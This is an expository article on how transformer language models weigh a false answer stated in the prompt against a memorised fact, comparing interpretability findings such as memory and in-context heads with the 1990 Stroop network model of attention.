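# Competition between contextual and memorised answers in transformers, compared with the Stroop model

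## Conflicting answers in a transformer and how researchers trace them

A large language model can take an answer from its weights, the numbers set by training, or from the text of the prompt. The two sources usually do not clash. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made them clash on purpose, using prompts that open with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask what the capital of Poland is. London is the *contextual answer* because it appears in the prompt, and Warsaw is the *memorised answer*, which the model gives from its weights when the prompt supplies none. A *conflict prompt* is one whose contextual and memorised answers differ.

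Either answer can be reasonable. A user may want to correct a fact that has changed since the model's training ended, and then the model should follow the prompt. But an attacker can plant a false statement in a document the model processes, and then the memorised answer is better. The Poland prompt doesn't indicate which case applies.

A similar conflict arises in the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The Stroop model, a small neural network from 1990, represents this conflict as two pathways that converge on shared response units. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Whether a transformer handles the competing answers London and Warsaw in a comparable way depends on which of its parts produce each answer.

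### From tokens to logits

A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters (another name for weights), splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that interpretability researchers still use, has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The figures for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B come from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which studied the two models side by side.

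Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part that moves information between token positions. It consists of several parallel *attention heads*, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that these steps form two separable operations. One set of parameters determines which tokens the head draws on, and another determines what it does with their content. Two heads can therefore draw on the same word and push the output in opposite directions.

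The second part is the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In a common interpretation, each unit between the two matrices detects a pattern in the input and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. This makes the MLP a natural place to look for stored facts.

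Heads and MLPs alike add their output to a running vector at each position, the *residual stream*. If x(l) is that vector after layer l, a(l) the sum of the layer's head outputs and m(l) the output of its MLP, then

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

The vector that leaves the last layer is the original token vector plus everything each head and MLP added at that position. To get a prediction, the model multiplies this vector by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The product with the "London" column is London's *logit*, its score as the next token.

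Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, the logit is a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with one term for each head in each layer, one for each MLP, and one for the original token. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

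Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this logit difference to score GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit for the correct name (here "Mary") was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

### The recall route and the copying route

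By 2023 researchers had separate accounts of how a transformer produces contextual and memorised answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the most detailed account of memorised answers in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only prompts that the model completed correctly and no conflict prompts.

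Geva and colleagues' account begins at the last token of the subject. They translated the vector there into vocabulary tokens, took the top 50, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, cancelling the output of early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. So the early MLPs add most of the information about the subject. For "Poland", that information would probably include Warsaw, along with much else.

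Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention in the middle and upper layers then brings the attribute there from the subject. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in those layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The attention heads also selected the attribute, since it ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector before attention put it first.

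The order "early MLPs, then late attention" describes some models well, but later work shows that it should not be assumed for others. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, examined models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on prompts like "The capital of France is". In their account, heads carry the country's name to the last position, and a deep MLP there turns "France" into "Paris", although one head in GPT-2 small did part of the conversion. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) again found early MLPs central in GPT-type models, but in Qwen-based models it found factual associations concentrated more in attention. On conflict prompts, if an MLP takes the last step, researchers who search only the heads will miss part of what raises the score for "Warsaw".

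Copying an answer from the context requires no stored fact. Elhage and colleagues found the copying mechanism in toy transformers with two layers and no MLPs, and called the heads responsible *induction heads*. Take the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". In an early layer, a head that always attends to the preceding token adds a trace of "is" to the position of "London". In a later layer, the induction head at the final "is" finds the matching trace at the position of "London" and copies that token, which raises its logit. More elaborate induction heads match more than one word.

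Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit. Random sequences make a clean test because memorised patterns can't help predict them. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models, the models became much worse at learning from earlier text, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

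*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to somewhat larger models. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of random other heads had little effect.

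Researchers first studied the routes to contextual and memorised answers separately, each on material where the other contributed little. Yu and colleagues in 2023 and Ortu and colleagues in 2024 used prompts that engaged both routes and asked which components favour which answer.

### Four tools

The *logit lens* shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that point. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens after layer 20 to the vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" as the top-ranked token and "Paris" as the third. On a conflict prompt, the lens can show the layer at which London overtakes Warsaw. The lens is an approximation, and it works badly in some models and in early layers. A token that ranks high halfway through the model may also have no influence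 on the final output.

*Head attribution* measures how much a head directly favours one answer over the other. Yu and colleagues took the head's output at the last position, multiplied it by the unembedding columns for London and for Warsaw, and subtracted one result from the other. They did this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b. The same calculation works for an MLP. The method leaves out indirect effects, so a head that affects the answer only through a later head scores near zero.

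Researchers use *ablation* to test whether a model's output depends on a component. They remove the component's output and run the rest of the model. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suspected that later components rely on that output having its usual average value, so they replaced it with its average over a set of similar sentences. This removes what varies between the sentences, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is copying a name.

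*Activation patching* finds the components that carry the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Louvre run. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the replaced component carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry that information.

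Patching is well suited to conflict prompts because the choice of prompts determines which components it identifies. Researchers can change London to Madrid and keep Poland to find the components that carry the contextual answer, or change Poland to France throughout and keep London to find those responsible for the memorised answer.

The direction of patching also affects the result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. Putting one head's working activation into a run that fails will restore the answer, which shows that the head is sufficient. But if a faulty activation is put into one head during a run that works, the other head still produces the answer, so neither head tests as necessary. Patching one site at a time can miss some interactions altogether, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised networks.

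### An example with numbers

Suppose a hypothetical model receives the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". At the last position, its components add the following amounts to the logits for "London" and "Warsaw".

| Component | London | Warsaw | London minus Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4.0 | 0.5 | +3.5 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Head C | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
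| First MLP | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Second MLP | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| **Sum** | **10.0** | **9.0** | **+1.0** |

London leads by 1.0, so it is *e* (about 2.7) times as probable as Warsaw. If all other tokens together have 10% of the probability, London has about 66% and Warsaw about 24%.

The last column shows the attribution results. Head A looks like a copying head and Head B like a fact-retrieval head, though each also adds a little to the other answer. A user can't see these contributions from the output probabilities alone. The same lead of 1.0 could come from two strong, opposing pushes or from one weak push towards London and none towards Warsaw.

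Zeroing Head A lowers London to 6.0 and Warsaw to 8.5, which makes Warsaw about 12 times as probable as London. This calculation holds the other rows fixed. In a real network, components in later layers would receive a changed residual stream and could add different amounts, which is why ablation and attribution sometimes give different results for the same head.

The table also leaves out normalisation, which most transformers apply to the final vector before the unembedding. They subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. (Llama 2 and some other models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square.) If the divisor is 2, London's lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5, and London is only about 1.6 times as probable as Warsaw.

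Within a single run, normalisation divides every row by the same number, so the rows keep their signs and proportions. It also adds a learned shift, which is the same for every prompt. But the divisor depends on the whole vector. A component that favours neither city can still narrow the gap between them by making the vector larger, and a contribution of 3.5 may not have the same effect on two different prompts. Wang and colleagues used unscaled products for GPT-2 small and acknowledged this problem. When they tried to approximate the normalisation, they found much the same relation between how strongly a head attends to a name and how much it raises that name's logit.

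## The 1990 Stroop model and what it commits to

### Words and colours in conflict

For *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935), the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop printed the names of five colours in inks that did not match them, such as "red" in blue ink. He had 70 students read 100 of these words aloud. They took 43.3 seconds on average, compared with 41.0 seconds for the same words in black, a difference Stroop did not consider reliable. Another 100 students named ink colours instead. They took 63.3 seconds for 100 coloured squares and 110.3 seconds for 100 conflicting words, which is 74% longer. MacLeod repeated both experiments for *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (1991) and got almost the same results. The conflict between word and ink added 0.4 seconds to reading 100 words and 42.5 seconds to naming 100 colours.

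Stroop never tested matching pairs, such as "red" in red ink, but later researchers did, and they timed single items. According to figures collected in *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990), people take roughly 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name a colour. A conflicting word usually adds about 100 milliseconds to colour naming, while a matching word saves only 20 to 50, an effect called *facilitation*. The colour has almost no effect on reading a word aloud, but Risko and colleagues (2006) pointed out that it can interfere with identifying the word when people respond by pressing a button.

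Stroop attributed the imbalance to training. People have learned to respond to a printed word by reading it, but they have learned many responses to a colour, such as admiring it or reaching for it. Later psychologists often explained the interference as a race, in which the word interferes because people read faster than they name colours. *A Horse Race of a Different Color* (Dunbar and MacLeod, 1984) tested this by printing words in unusual orientations, so that reading a word took considerably longer than naming its ink colour. The word still interfered with colour naming about as much as before.

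Another common account classed reading as automatic and colour naming as controlled, meaning that colour naming needs attention. MacLeod and Dunbar undermined this division in 1988 by teaching people to call four shapes by colour names. After a day's practice, a shape's colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not affect naming the colour. By the usual criteria, colour naming was now automatic, although it counts as controlled when it competes with reading. Cohen and colleagues concluded that reading and colour naming could use the same kind of mechanism and differ only in its strength, which grows with practice. They built a neural network to show that this difference was enough to produce the Stroop findings.

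### The network

The basic Stroop model has 12 units and handles two colours. In its colour pathway, one input unit stands for red ink and one for green, and both connect to the same two intermediate units. The word pathway has the same layout for the words RED and GREEN. All four intermediate units connect to two response units, "red" and "green". The pathways are not linked before the response units, and activation runs only from input to response. The remaining two units are task demand units, one for naming colours and one for reading words.

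The model works in cycles. In each cycle *t*, unit *j* adds up the activations of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection:

net_j(t) = Σ_i a_i(t) · w_ij.

A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. Each unit also has a *bias*, a constant that it adds to the sum. The unit then averages its net input over time:

avg_j(t) = τ · net_j(t) + (1 − τ) · avg_j(t − 1).

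This averaging gives the model a time course, and the constant τ sets how quickly the average catches up with the net input. If τ were 0.1 and a steady net input of 2 began at cycle 1, the average would be 0.2 after one cycle, 0.38 after two and 1.3 after ten. It would approach 2 but never exceed it.

The logistic function turns the average into an activation between 0 and 1:

a_j(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−avg_j(t))).

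The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising the input from 0 to 1 increases the activation from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from −4 to −3 increases the activation only from 0.02 to 0.05. The same signal therefore has a much larger effect on a unit that rests near 0 than on one that rests near −4.

Cohen and colleagues used this property to represent attention. Every intermediate unit has a bias of about −4, which keeps it in the flat region. An active task demand unit adds 4 to both intermediate units in its pathway, which brings them back to 0, where they are most sensitive to further input. Because both units receive the same amount, the task demand unit does not favour "red" or "green".

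To turn activations into a choice, the model keeps a running total of evidence for each response. The totals start at zero, and in every cycle each one changes by a random amount whose mean is

μ_i = 0.1 × (a_i − the highest activation among the other response units).

The random amounts have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the first total to reach 1.0 determines the response. If "red" has an activation of 0.75 and "green" 0.25, the total for "red" grows by 0.05 per cycle on average and takes about 20 cycles to reach the threshold. The researchers converted cycles into milliseconds by fitting a straight line to human response times. They also added random noise to the net input of every unit except the input units, so that response times varied from trial to trial as people's do.

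The network learned its weights by backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks today. Each training example turned on one task demand unit and either one colour or one word, never both, and the network had to activate the correct response unit. Every round of training included every word, but each colour appeared with a probability of only 0.1, so the network was trained on words ten times as often as on colours. Cohen and colleagues obtained comparable results with ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 when they adjusted other settings to compensate.

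The weights from the input units to the intermediate units started at +2 or −2, on the assumption that people can tell colours and word forms apart before they learn to name them. The weights from the intermediate units to the response units started small and random. After training, the word pathway had stronger connections than the colour pathway at both stages. The connections from the task demand units were set by hand and did not change during training.

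### How an ignored word affects the answer

Cohen and colleagues used the trained weights to illustrate the effect of attention. The input unit for the word RED excites its intermediate unit with a weight of 2.63, and the corresponding weight for red ink is 2.20. When the task is to name the colour, the word's intermediate unit receives no excitation from a task demand unit, so its net input is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37. The table shows the activation in this and the other cases, without noise and after the units have settled.

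| Intermediate unit | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Word, unattended | 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 | 0.20 |
| Colour, unattended | 2.20 − 4 = −1.80 | 0.14 |
| Colour, attended | 2.20 − 4 + 4 = 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Word, attended | 2.63 − 4 + 4 = 2.63 | 0.93 |

Attention strongly affects both pathways, but it does not shut either off. The ignored word still reaches an activation of 0.20, ten times its resting level of about 0.02. *A parallel distributed processing approach to automaticity* (Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1992), a later restatement of the theory, described this as information that "leaks" through the unattended channel.

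The leak then passes through the word pathway's stronger connections to the response units. Suppose, for illustration, that each intermediate unit excites its own response unit and inhibits the other, with a weight of 1.5 in the colour pathway and 2.5 in the word pathway. For the word GREEN in red ink, the "red" response unit receives 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35 from the colour and −0.20 × 2.5 = −0.50 from the word. The next table compares this stimulus with a matching word and a row of Xs. It leaves out noise, the gradual build-up of activation and the less active intermediate unit in each pathway.

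| Stimulus, when the task is to name the colour | Net input to "red" | Activation of "red" | Activation of "green" | Cycles to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED in red ink | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 14 |
| Row of Xs in red ink | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 17 |
| GREEN in red ink | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 25 |

"Red" wins in all three cases, so the ignored word changes only the speed of the answer. The word shifts the net input by 0.50 in either direction, yet a conflicting word slows the response by eight cycles and a matching word speeds it up by only three. This is partly because the logistic curve flattens towards the top, so a conflicting word lowers the activation of "red" by 0.09 while a matching word raises it by only 0.07. The threshold adds to the imbalance, since halving the gap between the two responses doubles the time needed to reach it.

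Cohen and colleagues attributed the imbalance between interference and facilitation in their simulations mainly to the logistic curve, and slightly to the averaging over time. They had not included either feature to produce the imbalance. Other researchers had proposed separate mechanisms for interference and facilitation, but the model showed that one mechanism could produce both.

When the task is reading, the attended word contributes 0.93 × 2.5 = 2.33 and the ignored colour only 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.21. By the same arithmetic, a conflicting colour delays the response by little more than half a cycle. The delay is small because the colour leaks less to begin with and its leak passes through weaker connections.

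Strong pathways also depend on attention in this model. When Cohen and colleagues gradually reduced the activity of the task demand units, both tasks slowed, but reading was less affected. Colour naming needed a more active task demand unit to overcome a conflicting word than to overcome a newly learned shape name. Cohen and colleagues later applied attention to the response units by giving a small negative bias to answers that never came up in the task. With this change, the model reproduced the results of an experiment in which people named pictures of animals. A conflicting word slowed people less if it named an animal that was never a correct answer. They took 748 milliseconds with these words and 781 with words from the answer set, while the model gave 750 and 777.

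### Early arrival and practice

If the word interfered only because it reached the response stage first, showing the colour early should make the colour interfere with reading the word. Glaser and Glaser tried this in 1982 with colours that appeared up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and found no effect on reading. Cohen and colleagues simulated the experiment by switching on the colour input some cycles before the word input. The early colour slightly affected the model's reading, but much less than a word affects colour naming when both appear together.

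The logistic function and the averaging explain why a head start helps so little. This simulation uses a bias of −4.9 for unattended units, because words interfere less when word and colour appear in separate places. With a weight of 2.20, the ignored colour's intermediate unit settles at a net input of −2.70 and an activation of about 0.06. A head start lets the unit reach that activation sooner but doesn't raise it further. An ignored word's unit settles at about 0.09 and again has the stronger connections to the response units.

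The simulation did not match the human data when the word appeared more than 200 milliseconds before the colour. People showed very little interference, whereas the model showed more than usual. The researchers suggested that people get used to a word that stays in view, a process the model lacks. They also acknowledged adjusting the bias of unattended units for each experiment. The model therefore explains why an unattended pathway has some influence and why a stronger one has more, but it does not predict how large that influence will be.

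Practice provides a more direct test of pathway strength. MacLeod and Dunbar had participants practise naming shapes for 20 days, with 2,520 trials per shape. By the end, the shapes strongly interfered with colour naming, and the colours affected shape naming much less than at the start. Cohen and colleagues added an untrained shape pathway to their network, gave it the same number of practice trials, and found the same reversal. Colour naming was the dominant task at the start of this training, with the same weights that had made it the weaker task against reading, so dominance depends on a pathway's strength relative to its competitor.

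This simulation fits the human data less well in two respects. Beginners named shapes faster than the new pathway could, so the simulation adds a slower, ready-made route for deliberate strategies, such as remembering that the orange shape looks like Florida. After five days of practice, when the two tasks were about equally strong, people showed substantial interference in both directions, but the model showed little in either, and changing its settings did not help. The model's account of interference is therefore most reliable when one pathway is clearly stronger.

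With practice, the model's response times also fell along a power law, as they do in many human skills, with large gains early and smaller ones later. Improvement slows because the error that drives learning shrinks, and because units near the top of the logistic curve gain little from stronger connections. But the power law held from the start only if the weights into the intermediate units were already in place. When the network had to learn those weights too, a long phase of slow improvement came before the power law.

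### Criticism and reply

The model was influential and, as Roelofs (2003) noted, explicit enough for others to test. A 2001 study of conflict monitoring used a version of it, according to Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007). Most of the original simulations had only two possible answers. In *Explorations of Cohen, Dunbar, and McClelland's (1990) Connectionist Model of Stroop Performance*, Kanne and colleagues (1998) examined the effect of adding more. Additional answers widened the gap between colour naming and reading in people but narrowed it in the model. Kanne and colleagues still considered the model a useful description of interference, but they argued that reading and colour naming are too different to be modelled with identical architectures.

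Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998), in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task*, replied that the test had left out part of the theory. Kanne and colleagues had trained a separate network for each number of answers, but people presumably use the same network in every experiment and shift their attention to the answers in use. Attention should also set every relevant unit to its most responsive level, an activation of 0.5. With two answers, the response units rest at that level automatically because excitation and inhibition cancel out. With three or four answers, the units do not rest there, and Kanne and colleagues had not corrected for this in their simulations.

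The reply's new simulation used the critics' trained weights for four answers and added biases that returned the response units in use to 0.5. The results below are in cycles, averaged over matching, neutral and conflicting stimuli.

| Possible answers | Reading | Colour naming | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 34.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 |

The gap now widened, though less than in people, and the simulation accounted for 91% of the variance in human response times across conditions. The model still showed too much facilitation, and the improvement required a different bias for each task and each number of answers. Cohen and colleagues argued that these values followed from their principle about attention, but they chose another bias, for colours and words not in use, by searching for a value that worked. They had not re-examined the training ratio,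 which is 5:1 in the reply and 10:1 in the 1990 paper. The exchange shows that the design can accommodate more answers, but not that it would have predicted the human pattern.

In their reply, the modellers also conceded a more basic limitation in how the model handles inhibition. An intermediate unit excites one response unit and inhibits the other, which is reasonable when there are only two answers and evidence for one is evidence against the other. This arrangement fails when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a smudged word could begin with R or P, continue with E or F and end with D or B. RED is the only word that fits all three positions. But if each possible letter inhibits the words it rules out as strongly as it excites the words it allows, the signals cancel and RED gains nothing. If the word units inhibit one another instead, RED can collect support from all three positions and suppress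 its rivals. The modellers had come to prefer this kind of competition within a layer, and had already built a simplified Stroop model that used it, though that model had no way to learn.

### Six commitments

Six features of the 1990 model matter more to its explanation than the number of units or their exact weights, which are incidental to the theory. Each feature can be compared with a transformer that has to choose between a contextual and a memorised answer. The use of a single unit for each colour or word is also incidental, since Cohen and colleagues found the same basic interference in preliminary work that spread each item over several units.

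1. Each source of an answer has its own pathway. The colour's intermediate units receive nothing from the word, and the word's receive nothing from the colour.
2. The pathways converge at the response units. Both add to the net input of the same units, and this is the first place where one answer can affect the other.
3. Strength comes from practice. Reading and colour naming use identical mechanisms, and reading dominates because more training has given it larger weights.
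4. The task signal carries no answer. A task demand unit makes a whole pathway more responsive and favours "red" and "green" equally.
5. Attention leaves a partial leak. The unattended pathway still affects the response units, and it affects them more if it is strong.
6. The answers compete over time. Activation and evidence build up over many cycles, so a conflict that leaves the final answer unchanged still delays it.

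The wider framework behind the 1990 model is less strict on two of these points. A group of units that directs attention to one pathway may also carry information in another, so a task signal can come from a component that has other functions. Pathways can also intersect at any point after the sensory stage, not just at the response, and interference then arises in whatever group of units they share. In other simulations, Cohen and colleagues found interference between two words that the network processed at the same time in a single pathway. A component that handled both London and Warsaw halfway through a transformer would therefore contradict the 1990 Stroop model but remain compatible with the wider framework.

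## Memory heads and in-context heads in the capital-city task

In the 1990 Stroop model, reading dominates colour naming because the network had more practice with words. If the same is true of language models, facts that appear often in their training text should be harder to override with a prompt. Most developers keep their training text private, but the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and capital appears in it.

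### Training frequency and the chosen answer

Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others, allowing for a few alternative names, which gave 62,992 conflict prompts. Each prompt uses a question-and-answer format, and the model replies with a full sentence. The reply counts as contextual if it contains the city from the prompt and as memorised if it contains the real capital. They tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion. They had no access to GPT-2's training text, so they used the counts from the Pile as an estimate.

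The researchers sorted the countries into ten groups by how many documents mention them. The models gave the memorised answer more often for countries mentioned in more documents, as a practice account predicts. The pattern was the same when they counted only documents that mention both the country and its capital, which is a closer measure of practice with the fact.

The models were also less likely to copy a city from the prompt the more often that city appears in the Pile. For example, they copied Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more often than Beijing. Every country appeared with every city, so this can't be because frequent cities were paired with frequent countries.

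Larger models gave more memorised answers, first for the most frequent countries and then, as the models grew further, for rarer ones. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in tests of recall without any conflict. It compared models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same Wikipedia text. The larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better at rarer ones. Some of the size effect may therefore reflect what the models know, since a model that never learned Poland's capital has no memorised answer to compete with "London".

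### The same test on 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They first asked for the capitals without a false statement in the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more right, so failure to recall the capital rarely explains why these models answer with the contextual city.

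The training text of the newer models is private, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers on conflict prompts for some of the models.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 6 | 30 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 11 | 67 | 39 |
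| Pythia-2.8b | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10 | 65 | 34 |
| Pythia-12b | 11 | 75 | 44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 | 9 | 12 |

Country frequency has a large effect in all five Pythia models, but the trend with model size is less steady than it seemed in 2023. Among the Pythia models, memorised answers peak at Pythia-2.8b, the largest one in the original experiment. Across all 31 models, larger ones still tend to give more memorised answers, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean that the rankings by size and by memorised answers agree perfectly).

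The country effect met the replication's criteria in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in the two largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, so Qwen3 may have stored even rare capitals so firmly that more repetition makes no difference. Alternatively, general word frequencies may not reflect the frequencies in Qwen3's training text. The first explanation resembles the diminishing returns from practice in the Stroop model. But if all of Qwen3's facts are strong and only practice mattered, Qwen3-14B should have given many memorised answers, and it gave almost none.

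The wording of the prompt accounts for much of this. Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" raised Qwen3-14B's preference for memorised answers from 0% to 95%. The model had clearly stored the capitals, but the question format favoured the city in the prompt. Similarly, in the Stroop model, attention can let the weaker pathway determine the response, while the stronger pathway affects only the response time. Counts of chosen answers can likewise hide differences in strength that a comparison of logits might reveal.

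The contextual answer's strength also depends on the prompt. Stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of contextual answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, without further training. In the Stroop model, by contrast, a word or colour is either present or absent, and its strength otherwise depends on trained weights and attention.

### Practice with a fact during training

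Comparing frequent and rare countries in a finished model tests the effect of practice only indirectly, since the countries differ in other ways. Gottesman and colleagues followed the same facts through the training of a model with 1 billion parameters. They had labelled every mention of an entity, such as a person or place, in its Wikipedia training text, so they knew how often France and Paris had appeared together in what the model had processed. At intervals during training, they gave it conflict prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is".

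After about a tenth of its first pass through the training text, the model gave the contextual answer 58% to 78% of the time, depending on how often the entities appeared together. After roughly one full pass, facts with strong associations were hard to override. This supports the parallel with practice better than the country counts do. Facts with weaker associations became harder to override after the first pass, then easier midway through training, and harder again at the end. The Stroop model improves steadily with practice, so it does not predict this reversal.

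The number of times a fact appears in training is also an incomplete measure of whether a model has learned it. Between checkpoints, the model forgot some facts that had just appeared more than 1,000 times and learned others that had appeared fewer than ten times. Facts that it had switched between answering correctly and incorrectly during training were easier to override at the end of training.

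### Why frequent cities are harder to copy

If copying a city from the prompt worked like reading in the Stroop model, models would copy frequent cities more readily. A city's frequency should make little difference if copying relied only on induction heads, which also work on random tokens. Yu and colleagues' result contradicts both predictions. The evidence for it still comes only from the Pythia and GPT-2 models they tested, because the 2026 replication reported no results for the frequency of the contextual city.

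Human data present a similar difficulty. *The loci of Stroop effects* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which people named the ink colour of words unrelated to colour. Models like the one from 1990 predict more interference from frequent words, because these have stronger connections to the response. Some early experiments agreed, but they used few words and repeated them many times. Better-controlled experiments have repeatedly found more interference from rare words, which the review calls "a potent challenge" to this class of model. The resemblance to rare cities is suggestive, but the causes may differ. A rare word may slow people down because it takes longer to process, whereas the transformer result concerns which answer the model gives.

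A second finding from Gottesman and colleagues suggests a cause in transformers. Their model was less likely to repeat "Rome" as the capital of France if France and Rome had often appeared together in training, although this mattered less than how often France had appeared with Paris. The model probably learns how France and Rome are related from texts that mention both, which may make it less likely to repeat the false statement. London appears alongside many countries, so the same effect could reduce copying of "London" in many prompts. Having learned that London is the capital of the United Kingdom may also make the model less likely to copy it, since Yu and colleagues also found less copying of cities that often appear with their own country.

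On this explanation, the memorised side includes evidence against London as well as for Warsaw. The Stroop model could represent such evidence, since its connections can inhibit a response. But someone would have to add a connection from Poland to London that strengthens with training, and the 1990 account gives no reason to expect such a connection.

### Finding and reversing head 15.7

Yu and colleagues applied head attribution to Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, to find which heads contributed to each answer. They used 100 prompts that the model had answered from context and 100 that it had answered from memory, spread evenly over the frequency groups. Most heads' contributions varied from one batch of prompts to the next, but some heads consistently promoted the memorised answer and others the contextual one. The researchers called these *memory heads* and *in-context heads*.

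They then multiplied each candidate head's value vectors, which hold the content the head takes from other tokens, by a constant α. Setting α to 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes its effect, and a negative number reverses it. The memory head with the strongest effect was 15.7 (head 7 in layer 15), and α = −0.7 worked best for producing contextual answers.

In the earlier numerical example, head B adds 0.5 to the logit for "London" and 3.0 to the logit for "Warsaw", and London leads by 1.0. With α = −0.7, the head would instead subtract 0.35 from London and 2.1 from Warsaw. If nothing else changed, London's lead would grow to 5.25, compared with 3.5 if the head were silenced.

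On the full set of prompts, reversing head 15.7 raised contextual answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed both frequency effects, so the model gave contextual answers about equally often for frequent and rare countries, and for frequent and rare cities. If a city's frequency weakened the copying itself, some of the city effect should have remained. Its disappearance is weak evidence that the effect comes from the memory side, because contextual answers were so common after the change that there was little room for differences.

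The opposite change, strengthening head 15.7, was much less successful and raised memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLPs store much of the factual knowledge, so changing attention alone is not enough. This would fit Lv and colleagues' finding that a late MLP can turn a country into its capital.

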